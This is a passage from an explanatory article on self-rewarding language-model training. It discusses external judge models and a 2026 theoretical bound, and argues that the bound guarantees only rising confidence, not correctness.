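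The quality of the judge still mattered. When Wang and colleagues replaced self-judgement with AutoJ, an external judging model, the 6-billion-parameter version gave results similar to self-judgement and the 13-billion-parameter version gave clearly better ones, both with and without the new way of forming pairs. Their method also depends on self-rewarding producing at least some improvement, which the method can amplify but not create.

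### What the 2026 theory guarantees

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* gives a mathematical reason to expect self-labelling to stabilise. In its analysis, the reward is the log-probability of a response under the current model, which is also the training reference. The paper describes the starting model π_0 by a number κ_0, the average of 1/π_0(y*|x) over prompts x, where y* is the model's most probable response to x. If that response always has a probability of one half, κ_0 is 2. A less confident model has a higher κ_0.

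The paper first shows that one round may not be enough. In the worst case, the trained model's top response still has a probability of at most one half for a share of prompts at least on the order of √(κ_0 log|Π| / n), where n is the number of training pairs and |Π| is the number of models that training can choose from.

The guarantee for repeated rounds rests on three assumptions:

- The best solution to each round's training objective is among the models that training can reach.
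- In every round and for every prompt, the top response has a probability of at least c, which is above zero.
- The top response's log-probability always exceeds that of the runner-up by at least γ, which is also above zero.

After T rounds, the share of prompts for which the top response has a probability of 1 − δ or less is then, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

(1 / (γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ_0 / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

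The second term in the square brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The paper concludes that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model.

The definitions support a weaker conclusion. The minimum c is taken over every round, including the start, so 1/c is at least κ_0. The first term never shrinks, so it is always at least as large as the second term was at the start. More rounds can therefore reduce the bound by at most half, and an unconfident starting model still weakens the bound through c.

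The bound is also very loose for responses of normal length. If the most probable response has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. Leaving aside γ, δ and constants, the bound is then uninformative until n, the number of pairs per round, exceeds about 1.4 billion. SPA's largest round used 30,000 pairs.

More importantly, the guarantee is only that the model becomes more confident, which doesn't make its answers correct. Under the exact solution to the training objective, each round makes π_{t+1} proportional to π_t raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 1, this squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. If the starting model gives a wrong answer a probability of 60% and the right one 40%, the wrong answer rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. This counts as success under the theory. An exact update never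 changes how the responses rank by probability, so the starting model's favourite answer stays the favourite in every later round, even if it is wrong.
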